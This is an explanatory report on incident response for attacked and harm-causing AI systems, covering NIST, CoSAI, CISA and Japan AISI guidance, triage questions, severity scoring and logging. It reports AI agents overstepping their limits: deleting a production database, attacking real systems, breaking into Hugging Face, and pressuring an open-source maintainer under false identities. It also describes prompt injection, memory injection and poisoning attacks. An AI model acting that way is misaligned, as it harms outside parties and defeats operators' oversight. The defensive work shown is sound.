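# Incident response for AI systems that are attacked and AI systems that cause harm

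## The two kinds of AI incident and the documents responders use

Incident response means preparing for, detecting, containing, repairing and learning from harmful events in computer systems. Most large organisations have people who do this, and their practices come from decades of dealing with break-ins, viruses and stolen passwords. AI systems add two kinds of incident. Someone may attack the AI system itself, for example by stealing it or corrupting the data it learns from. Or the AI system may cause harm while its security is intact, as when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions or a program with access to a company's email takes an action nobody asked for. Written guidance is much more developed for attacks on AI systems than for harm caused by them.

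### The response cycle

The standard American text on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. It dates from 2004 and was originally meant to help organisations set up a response function, as Nelson (2026) recalled in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), treats response as part of an organisation's year-round risk management.

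Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever its cause. They take their definition of an incident from a 2014 US statute, which describes it as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaches or threatens to breach the law, security policy or acceptable use rules. The second part of that definition doesn't require an attacker, but all seven of their example incidents, which range from ransomware to a vendor's compromised software, involve one.

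To see how the cycle runs in an ordinary case, suppose an intruder has stolen a network administrator's password. Preparation is what the organisation did beforehand: listing its systems, making backups and deciding who may shut what down. Detection and analysis start with an alarm, perhaps a login at four in the morning from an unfamiliar address, and end when the team judges that this is an incident and estimates how far it reaches. Containment stops the harm from spreading before anyone knows its cause, so the team locks the account and disconnects the machines it touched. Eradication removes the cause, here the stolen password and any hidden way back in that the intruder left. In recovery, the team checks that the systems are safe to run and returns them to service. Afterwards it works out what went wrong and changes its preparations.

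NIST used to draw these steps as a circle of four phases. That suited a time when, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and the work was usually over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues rearranged the steps under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the standing work of setting policy, knowing one's risks and keeping safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as someone learns them. Organisations are told they can use whichever cycle suits them.

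The third revision deliberately contains few instructions for doing any of this. Nelson and colleagues argue that methods change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed publication to cover them. A responder who wants steps needs a playbook, which is a written procedure for one type of incident that sets out who does what and in which order.

### Models, prompts and agents

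A model is a program whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. A large model has many billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy saved at one point in training. The prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. It usually combines standing instructions from the company that runs the product (the system prompt), the user's message, and often documents that the software has fetched from a store. Fetching documents this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives all of this as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a document can work as an instruction. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools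 such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The surrounding software passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats. A model on its own only produces text, but tools let it make payments or delete files.

Three parties may have a stake in an AI incident: the developer that built the model, the deployer that runs it in a product or process, and the affected party, which may be neither of them.

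### AI as the object and AI as the subject

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to include AI in incident response standards and practices. On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on responding to what it described as a new class of incidents, in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". In the opening session, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*.

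One kind of AI incident is an attack on an AI system, which NIST calls an AI cybersecurity incident. The working definition comes from a playbook that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, published in January 2025. It covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, another system that the AI system enables or has created, or information stored on either. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, corrupting its training data breaches integrity, and flooding the service with requests until it goes down breaches availability.

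Raunak and Cihon's examples include adversarial inputs, such as prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. They also include model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change what the model does. An attacker may also query the model to reconstruct its training data (model inversion) or to learn whether a given person's record was in it (membership inference). The last two examples are compromise of the supply chain (ready-made models, datasets, hardware, firmware) and of the cloud or other infrastructure that the system runs on.

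The other kind is the AI-induced incident, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without anyone having compromised the system's security. Responders may limit the definition to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon divide the examples into misuse and malfunction. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a biological weapon, and a state running cyber operations through many accounts at one AI provider. Malfunction includes invented facts, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm, operational failure in settings such as critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, where a system satisfies its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose.

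An event counts as an attack as soon as damage is imminent, but the definition of an AI-induced incident, as worded, requires that harm has already happened. It would exclude an agent that almost wiped a hospital's database. US agencies have since closed part of this gap by adding a term for near-misses of one sub-type, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits.

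The line between the categories is also less firm than it looks on the slides. They list distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as misuse when a threat actor uses it to make an uncensored version. They list model theft as an attack, although distillation can copy much of a model's ability without access to the weights. At the same workshop, McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, divided the field into accidents, security incidents and misuse. He added that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, because a request that gets past them has defeated a control. That seems right, and it changes the work, because the provider can look for and repair a bypassed guardrail. When a criminal has used a permitted function, the provider has little to fix beyond the criminal's account.

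Some incidents that involve AI fit neither category. Nelson pointed out that attackers can also use AI as a deceiver, to write better phishing emails, or as a force-multiplier, to run a whole campaign. He asked what guidance for response teams should add when the victim's own systems contain no AI. That victim still faces an ordinary intrusion, so SP 800-61r3 applies as it stands.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The cases came from public media, though, and journalists are more likely to hear about a discriminatory algorithm than about stolen weights that the owner keeps quiet. The data also predate the wide use of agents. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* gives a more recent forecast from the Gartner analyst Craig Porter, who expects internal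 policy violations and misguided AI behaviour to cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. Neither figure measures current incidents, but together they suggest that harm without an attacker is not the exception.

### Where software playbooks fit badly

Software teams usually try to reproduce a reported bug, but this may not work with an AI model because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. If a harmful answer appears in 2% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs will all be clean is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It takes roughly 150 runs for that chance to drop to 5%. A few good answers after a repair are therefore very weak evidence that it worked. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says investigators need the raw output from the time of the incident because they may never see it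 again.

In conventional software, the fault is usually in a line of code or a setting, and a patch can fix it without changing the rest. A model's behaviour is spread across its weights, and usually nobody can identify which ones caused a bad answer. The remedies CoSAI lists are therefore indirect: removing bad data, going back to an earlier version of the model, rewriting the system prompt or filtering the output. Any of these can also change behaviour unrelated to the incident.

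Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It warns that a team may fail to grasp how far an incident reaches, or may switch off far more than it needs to. The institute proposes judging AI systems by observability and controllability, meaning whether responders can see what the system is doing and whether they can contain it.

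Standard incident response fits worst when an AI system causes harm without an intruder. If a chatbot flatters a user into self-harm, responders have no account to lock or backdoor to remove, and the service looks normal in the network logs. Participants in the NIST workshop described other difficulties that also apply to attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The usual monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, and isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services through its tools. Some participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

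CoSAI filled each of NIST's functions with AI-specific tasks and needed no new phase. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may put new weights into production. Under Respond, it swaps in a safe snapshot and revokes leaked keys. Under Recover, it retrains from a trusted baseline and tests the result before full return to service. This suggests that the existing order of steps still works, although Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop, as an open question, whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. The content of the steps has to change, most of all at eradication, which cannot mean removing an intruder in an AI-induced incident.

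### The main playbooks and frameworks

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new term does not indicate how capable a system is. Older documents still say AI, so responders will find both terms used for the same systems.

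The oldest of the AI-specific documents is CISA's playbook (2025), from which NIST took its definition of an attack. CISA released it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and foreign governments. Despite its name, the playbook is about companies and agencies voluntarily sharing information on AI security. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it is meant for AI providers, developers and adopters. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, followed later in 2025 with a guide to generative AI incidents. The guidebook that Brennen presented comes from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies.

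Japan AISI wrote its January 2026 approach book for senior managers, response teams and policymakers who need to understand the reasoning behind incident response before they write their own procedures. The book's aim differs from a playbook's, and Japan AISI states that it is not a list of best practices.

The newest and narrowest document is a set of ten key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, published by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) on October 16, 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary and based partly on SP 800-61r3. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers can use them too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the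 script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are not aimed at the outside organisations whose systems such agents have entered, because those organisations were not training or evaluating anything. He has services to sell to those organisations, but he is correct about the stated audience.

| Document | Date | Written for | Legal force | Incidents covered |
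|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook, from CISA | January 14, 2025 | AI providers, developers and adopters | Voluntary | Attacks on AI systems, and the sharing of information about them |
| SP 800-61r3, by Nelson and colleagues | April 2025 | Security leaders and responders in most organisations | Guideline for US federal agencies; voluntary for others | Cybersecurity incidents in general |
| OWASP guide to generative AI incidents | 2025 | Security teams | Voluntary | Incidents in generative AI applications |
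| Framework V1.0, from CoSAI | October 27, 2025 | Security leaders, engineers, responders, compliance staff | Voluntary | Both kinds in the taxonomy; attacks only in the sample playbooks |
| Approach book, from Japan AISI | January 2026 | Senior managers, response teams, policymakers | Guidance | AI incidents broadly, including uncontrolled behaviour |
| In-Q-Tel guidebook, presented by Brennen | Presented May 2026 | Practitioners | Voluntary | Failures with and without an attacker |
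| Key practices, from NIST, NSA and CISA | October 16, 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary | Control incidents |

None of the AI-specific documents binds a private company. Legal duties come from elsewhere, chiefly from laws on reporting.

CoSAI's framework is a long technical document with worked procedures, and a responder may well consult it first. (The cover is dated October 27, 2025, but the line recording the board's approval gives the same day in 2026, which looks like a misprint.) Its taxonomy covers poisoning, theft and prompt injection, as well as harmful output in response to harmless prompts and output that is unacceptable in a particular region or culture. It also has an entry for "Rogue Agentic AI", with the mild example of an agent that closes a curtain because the user said thanks. The executive summary adds algorithmic bias and decisions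 that nobody can justify to a regulator.

The sample library is another matter. It holds six playbooks in a machine-readable format, so that security software can run some of the steps:

- detection of poisoned training data;
- prompt injection through user input, retrieved content or an agent's configuration;
- memory injection, in which an attacker gets false entries into the memory that an agent consults later;
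- Poison-RAG, in which an attacker plants misleading tags in a document store;
- theft of cloud credentials by tricking a server into requesting them, a method that also works where no AI is present;
- AgentPoison, which targets an agent's memory and its document store together.

All of CoSAI's sample playbooks concern attacks, as do the five case studies that follow them, one of which is the Capital One data breach, an ordinary cloud intrusion. CoSAI also tells organisations to have playbooks for bias, drift, the misuse of agents and hallucinated critical data, but it provides no samples of these. The attack playbooks vary in depth. The one for prompt injection sets out different actions, such as suspending the session or taking the agent offline, depending on where the injected text came in. The one for poisoned training data has only two working steps, in which a script scans the dataset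 for anomalies and a person reviews the scores. It doesn't say what to do if the data turn out to be poisoned.

### NIST's plan for SP 800-61

In November 2026 NIST published its account of the May workshop as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. MeriTalk quotes the agency's warning that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This division follows the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon announced in May.

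Alongside the update, NIST plans related guidance on incidents that involve training data, models, agents, infrastructure and the supply chain. It also describes a separate set of voluntary principles for agents that step outside their task during training and evaluation. The October key practices already fit that description. ExecutiveGov also mentions possible revisions to NIST's guides on log management (SP 800-92) and sharing threat information (SP 800-150), and a standing community in which government, industry and researchers would compare cases.

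The plan has no deadlines, and Part B is the less certain half. In the meantime, a deployer whose chatbot harms a customer can take the general response cycle from SP 800-61r3 and a name for the incident from CoSAI, but will have to write most of the procedure itself.

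## Deciding whether the system was attacked or failed on its own

When someone first reports an AI incident, its cause is seldom clear. If an agent has deleted a folder or a chatbot has given out a stranger's address, the cause could be an attack or a malfunction. Triage is the quick sorting before a full investigation, when the team decides how urgent the report is, what kind of incident it probably is and who should deal with it.

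*Preparing IR for AI Incidents with Gerard Johansen*, a set of training slides from Black Hills Information Security (2026), warns that AI incidents have "no real concrete definition" and sorts them into three classes: attackers who use AI, attacks on AI, and incidents that start inside the organisation. In-Q-Tel (2026) divides failures into unintentional ones, such as data drift, discrimination and user error, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and model extraction. Using either scheme requires knowing the source of the incident. This is often unknown in the first hours, so triage should begin with questions that don't depend on it.

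### Four questions, in order

1. Is harm still happening?
2. What can the system reach?
3. Did the operator, an adversary or nobody direct the action?
4. What has changed: the weights, the prompt, a data store, the infrastructure or nothing?

The first two answers tell the team what to stop. The other two determine the repair.

Harm can continue after an agent stops. Mitiga's co-founder, writing in TechRadar, advises responders to look for what the agent left behind, such as published software, new app permissions and notes for other agents. He says the outside victims of AI laboratories' agents in 2026 included a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, the public library of Python software. Shutting down the agent would not have removed the package from any of them. A chatbot may still be giving other users the same bad advice long after the conversation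 that led to a complaint has ended.

The team establishes reach by listing every account, key and tool that the system can use, including those it has never used. Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult explains in IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026) that an agent with permission to read several data sources, call management interfaces and retrieve secrets can combine these permissions in ways nobody considered when approving each one. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

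Knowing whether an action was permitted doesn't show who directed it, though. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an operator may let an agent inspect code without letting it contact the project's maintainer. The responder should start with the task as the operator wrote it, then read everything else that entered the prompt before the first bad action: user messages, fetched documents, tool results and stored memories. If none of these contains the direction, the responder can provisionally conclude that nobody directed the action. The agent's own explanation needs to be checked too. Account names can also mislead. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August 2026 that it becomes hard to tell who acted when people share their credentials with an agent.

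To check whether anyone has changed the system, the team compares what is running with saved copies. If the weights file's digital fingerprint (hash) matches that of the released version, nobody has changed the file since release, but a backdoor planted during training would pass this check. The team also compares the system prompt with its approved version and reviews recent additions to the document store and changes to accounts and settings. Finding no changes doesn't rule out an attack, because a prompt injection in an ordinary message may alter nothing permanently.

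### What counts as a control incident

National Law Review gives the full definitions from the October 2026 practices by NIST, the NSA and CISA. In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or its means of human oversight. An SI control near-miss is an event that stops short of an incident but makes one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take the action. Examples outside computer security include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery.

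A control incident doesn't require damage. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safeguards turned off. Eurasia Review reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but these look like control incidents rather than near-misses because the agents had gone beyond the exercise.

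An older term, loss of control, covers only more serious cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), uses it for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that places one unauthorised order could cause a control incident that falls far short of loss of control.

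An agent that obeys a prompt injection has left the task its operator set, but the agencies still treat its action as instructed because an attacker wrote the instruction. They treat an intentionally planted backdoor the same way, since the attacker sets the behaviour during training and later activates it with the trigger. Actions that result from a tendency no one planted, which the model acquired by accident, are uninstructed. OpenAI's researchers attributed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to training that had rewarded such behaviour, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* The break-in still counts as uninstructed, because rewarding a habit in training isn't the same as ordering a break-in.

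### The dispute over "uninstructed"

These causes need different repairs, which is the main reason to separate them. Research by the security company Darktrace, described in IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?*, illustrates both. Its researchers found that attackers could tamper with the harness, the software that manages an agent's memory and tools, and make the agent treat its work as part of an authorised security test. They also saw agents in a simulated company use hacking techniques to reach an objective, reportedly with no attacker present and no instruction to hack. After tampering, the responder can secure the harness and discard the false history. In the simulated company there was no planted text to remove, and another agent with the same model and a similar task might also turn to hacking, so the operator would have to narrow the agent's permissions, change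 the task or ask the developer to retrain the model.

BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, disputes the distinction in a sponsored article on the news site BleepingComputer, which Lebanon24 summarises. The company argues that the first question in any incident is whose credentials were used, and that why it happened can wait. At that point the agent's intent is usually unknown, and the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. In that log, a hijacked or misled agent looks like a compromised service account working faster. Mitiga's co-founder makes a related complaint in TechRadar that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, its harness, the host machine and the network, but leave out the identity layer of tokens and app permissions through which a deployed agent acts.

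Both companies have products to sell here, but they describe the first hours accurately. BeyondTrust's argument is weaker against the definition itself, which depends on whether anyone directed the action, not on what the agent intended. Evidence of that direction may be in text that reached the model, and a team that has kept the prompts can look for it. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* recommends recording the prompt, goal, tools, credentials and intermediate decisions, since investigators without them have to infer intent from traces in the infrastructure. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds much of that record, so the customer may have to begin with the evidence BeyondTrust describes. Even with a full record, investigators can conclude that nobody directed the action only by ruling out the alternatives, because a backdoor's trigger need not look like an instruction.

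The obvious reply to BeyondTrust is that containment can start before anyone knows the cause, and this is right for the agent under suspicion. The team pauses it, cuts off its credentials and preserves the evidence regardless of who directed it. Waiting can be expensive, as BeyondTrust's own example shows. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside AI providers had leaked. It said 1.4% of users were affected, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder could revoke a key, through the provider that had issued it, and the holder might not have known about the leak. Warning account holders did not require classifying the incident first.

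The reply is less useful for deciding what else to stop. Under the October practices, the operator decides whether to pause similar agents based on severity, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* But which agents count as similar depends on the cause. If the model has a bad tendency, the similar agents are those running the same model on comparable tasks. If someone planted an instruction in a document, they are any agents that read that document, whatever model they use. A team that guesses the cause wrong may leave a dangerous agent running or, as Japan AISI fears, shut down far more than necessary. The sensible course is to stop the suspect agent at once, set the wider pause by severity, and revise it as soon as the team knows the cause.

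Published incident rates don't show how likely it is that a deployer's own agent acted without instruction. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24. The British test found unauthorised activity in about one run in 12, under conditions chosen to bring out the agents' maximum capabilities.

Labeling an incident too early can also send the report to the wrong people. A vendor's comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* alleges that OpenAI first classed one agent incident as misalignment rather than a security incident, and that the incident became public only when researchers published their findings. Whether or not that account is fair, a team can avoid this problem by involving both its security staff and the people responsible for the model until the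 evidence rules out either an attack or a model failure.

### Incidents that belong to two classes

An agent that breaks into another organisation causes a control incident for its operator and a cyber intrusion for the victim. The operator needs to find out why its agent went there, while the victim needs to get it out and repair the damage. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that an intruder's methods are the same whether a person or an AI agent is behind them, so the victim can start work without knowing which it was.

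Sophos also describes a case that is hard to fit to the definition. In an exercise, Anthropic's model Claude had to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario. The operator told it in the prompt that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and attacked them. In one incident it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. On a strict reading the action was uninstructed, because the operator had asked for an attack only on fictional targets. But saying that nobody directed it would be misleading, because the operator set the goal and gave the model false information about its environment. Here the responder can learn more about what to repair from the configuration error than from the label.

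Raunak and Cihon's distinction between model theft and misuse can also depend on a purpose that the responder can't see. A provider that sees thousands of accounts collecting its model's answers can't tell from the traffic whether whoever runs them wants a cheap copy of the model or an uncensored one. In either case, it can limit the accounts and record both theft and misuse as possible classes.

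### Scoring severity

A team can use an incident's class to anticipate the kind of repair needed, and its severity to decide how fast to move and how many people to alert. National Law Review lists severity scoring among the agencies' recommended preparations but describes no scale. The illustrative scale below, which a team could adapt, uses four properties that matter for AI systems.

| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 |
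|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user, session or test environment | Many users or several internal systems | Other organisations' systems or the general public |
| Reversibility | The team can undo the effects quickly | Repair needs backups or outside help | Permanent loss, disclosure or injury |
| Speed | People can step in between actions | Several actions pass before anyone reacts | The damage may be done before anyone reads the alert |
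| Autonomy | A person checks each action | A person reviews results at intervals | No one checks during the task |

Adding the four scores together can rank a less harmful incident above a more harmful one. An agent that works fast and unsupervised in a sealed test environment might score 1 each for reach and reversibility and 3 each for speed and autonomy, for a total of 8. An assistant that sends one irrecoverable payment after careless human approval might score 3 for reversibility and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 6. A better rule takes the higher of reach and reversibility, then adds one level if speed and autonomy both score 3. This puts the payment at level 3 and the test agent at level 2. At levels 3 and 4, the team also pauses similar agents.

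An approval button should lower the autonomy score only if people read what they approve. @IT reports that NIST warned in August that users who face constant approval requests may start approving them by reflex. Coding agents could generate many such requests. According to BeyondTrust, over four weeks they asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. If a score is uncertain, the team should use the higher plausible value until evidence supports a lower one.

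### Five invented reports

A travel company's assistant is emailing booking records to an unknown address. Because the harm is continuing and the assistant can reach the whole booking database, the team blocks its outgoing mail and database access. In the prompt log, the team then finds an instruction hidden in a hotel brochure that the assistant had fetched. An adversary directed the action by planting text in the document store, and the weights and system prompt match their saved copies, so this is a prompt injection attack. Reach scores 2, but reversibility scores 3 because nobody can recall the emails. The assistant sent them quickly and without review, which brings the incident to level 4.

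A bank's chatbot has promised about 40 customers a refund that doesn't exist. It may repeat the promise, so the bank takes the topic offline. Nobody asked the chatbot to invent the refund, and neither its prompt nor its documents have changed, so this is an AI-induced incident caused by a malfunction. It isn't a control incident, because the chatbot is not an agent, has no tools and only answered questions. Reach and reversibility both score 2, and staff can step in between conversations, so the incident stays at level 2.

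In a laboratory test, an agent that should be working offline tries to contact 200 internet addresses in a minute. The task doesn't mention the internet, the logs contain no planted instruction, and nothing has changed. The gateway blocks every attempt, so this is a near-miss, though one open address could have made it a control incident. The scores are 1 for reach, 1 for reversibility and 3 for both speed and autonomy, which gives level 2, but the laboratory still needs to find out why the agent tried to connect.

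A university discovers that someone is using a contractor's stolen token to copy a research database. It revokes the token and checks what else the token could access. It has no prompt to read, so it can't tell who or what directed the copying, and it handles the case as an ordinary intrusion. It can't recall the copied data, so the incident is at least level 3. Two weeks later, an AI laboratory writes that its agent did this during an evaluation, without instruction from anyone. The laboratory records a control incident, but the university still treats the case as an intrusion.

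A logistics firm's agent that reroutes late parcels has created a new administrator account. The team pauses the agent, disables the account and revokes the agent's credentials. The log contains the task and the user messages, and neither mentions accounts, so the team provisionally calls this a control incident. The incident scores 2 for reach, 2 for reversibility and 3 for both speed and autonomy, which puts it at level 3. The team therefore also pauses four other agents that run the same model.

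On the third day an analyst checks the agent's memory, which the log didn't cover. One entry is an instruction to create a "backup administrator" whenever a parcel is late, and it came from a customer's support ticket. The team now classifies the incident as an attack through memory injection and raises it to level 4 because an outsider may have used the new account to copy data. The team deletes the entry and stops support tickets from writing to memory. Three of the four paused agents don't use that memory and can restart after a check. A sixth agent, which runs a different model and nobody had thought to pause, has also been reading the same memory.

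## Preparing records, roles and the means to switch a system off

The logistics firm overlooked its sixth agent because nobody had listed which agents read the shared memory. A team can compile such a list during an incident, although this delays the response. But the team can't recover the exact answer a chatbot gave in March, or a web page as it stood before its owner edited it, unless someone kept a copy.

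*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop, describes how to prepare one AI system at a time (the title slide has the wrong year). Saul runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers through security incidents. He has found that the customers who respond fastest to AI incidents had prepared better, even when they have no more tools or staff than others. He gave no figures for this, but the gaps he described are specific enough for any organisation to check for.

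### An inventory of one system

Saul advises choosing a single AI system and taking four steps:

1. Catalogue its non-human identities, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to log in.
2. Map its data flows, from training data and retrieved documents to outputs and user feedback.
3. Document how it fails, including where an attack could pass for normal behaviour.
4. Build one containment decision tree, showing what the team can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost.

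An insurer might have an assistant that answers questions about claims and makes payments of up to $200. The assistant runs on a vendor's model, reads the claims database through a service account and pays through a token. Saul says that identities like these are often missing from a response team's inventory, so the team can't tell what a stolen one can access or how to revoke it. For each identity, the insurer should record the owner, the permissions, the usual behaviour and a tested way to revoke it. If the call centre's software uses the same payment token, revoking it will also stop the call centre from paying claims.

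The data map covers policy documents, claims records, customers' messages and the letters they upload. Outsiders write those letters, so they could contain prompt injections. The map should also give the current version of the model and the system prompt, and a contact at each vendor who answers at night. If anyone trains models on the conversations, CoSAI wants a record of which user inputs went into which training set. Without that record, a team that finds a malicious message can't tell which later models were trained on it. The insurer might list invented policy terms and a slow rise in the average payment as failure modes, though the rise could come from either fraud or a stormy month.

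The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends a bill of materials for each AI system, a machine-readable list of its components and where they came from. The recommendation follows a G7 proposal that covers models, training, datasets, licences and infrastructure, among other things, with hashes and digital signatures to reveal tampering. The insurer could use such a list to find every product that uses a compromised base model. The institute acknowledges that the list doesn't cover how a system behaves in operation, so it wouldn't reveal that the assistant had started paying false claims.

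### The records an investigator will need

CoSAI proposes twelve log fields. The table covers six of them, and its last column adds details that keep the records usable months later.

| Field | What an investigator can learn | Details to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether someone attacked or misled the model, and what it was supposed to do | The system prompt and settings in force |
| Output | What the user saw, and whether it included private data | The raw text, before and after any filter |
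| Model name and version | Whether the trouble began with an update or a swapped model | The vendor's exact version label |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the bad content came from the document store | The text as it stood at the time |
| Tool calls | What an agent did, and with which inputs | The tool's response |
| Session identifier | Which events in different systems belong together | The same identifier in each tool's own log |

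Suppose a customer complains that an insurer's assistant told her that her policy covers flood damage. The insurer uses the session identifier to find the conversation. The output shows whether the assistant said so, and the tool calls show whether it also paid her. If a retrieved document contains the error, the insurer corrects it and searches for other sessions that used the document. If the documents are right, the model probably invented the answer, and the insurer can use the version field to check whether similar complaints began with an update.

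CoSAI's remaining fields are the time, the identity behind each action, token use, response time, a confidence score and measures of drift. The list has no separate field for the system prompt or for settings such as randomness, so a team that copies it should add both, as CoSAI's advice on forensics calls for them.

Only the stored output can show what this customer read. A rerun may give a different answer, because a model's answers vary between runs and the vendor may have changed the model since. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. This presumably means a record of the conditions under which the system ran, such as its prompt, settings and documents. With that record, the insurer can rerun the question under the original conditions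 and estimate how often the error occurs.

An existing log can also be useless. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports on a reference design for logging that CISA released in August. CISA warns that data may arrive too late, carry unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries that investigators can't use. Saul suggests a reference card that links each business function to an investigation question, the log that should answer it and the query to run. Analysts would then practise retrieving the evidence, which can reveal that nobody has permission to open the log.

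The NIST workshop report, IR 8621, treats evidence as one of the main gaps. ExecutiveGov says that participants made "reasoning-layer telemetry", which records what happens between the prompt and the action, a technical priority. They also wanted ways to trace work that passes through several agents, and common formats for documenting incidents. An earlier NIST study, AI 800-4, found similar problems in monitoring generally. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists logs scattered across infrastructure and the lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools. For now, each organisation has to choose which fields to record and check that they work together.

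### Storage cost and privacy

Storage cost is a weak reason for not keeping full text. Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day with five answers each, or 100,000 calls to the model. Each call sends about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns 500. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 34 kilobytes per call, or 35 with the other fields. The logs grow by 3.5 gigabytes a day, or about 1.3 terabytes a year. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, a full year of logs costs about $26 a month to store. Loading them into a searchable platform at an assumed $1 per gigabyte adds about $1,300 a year.

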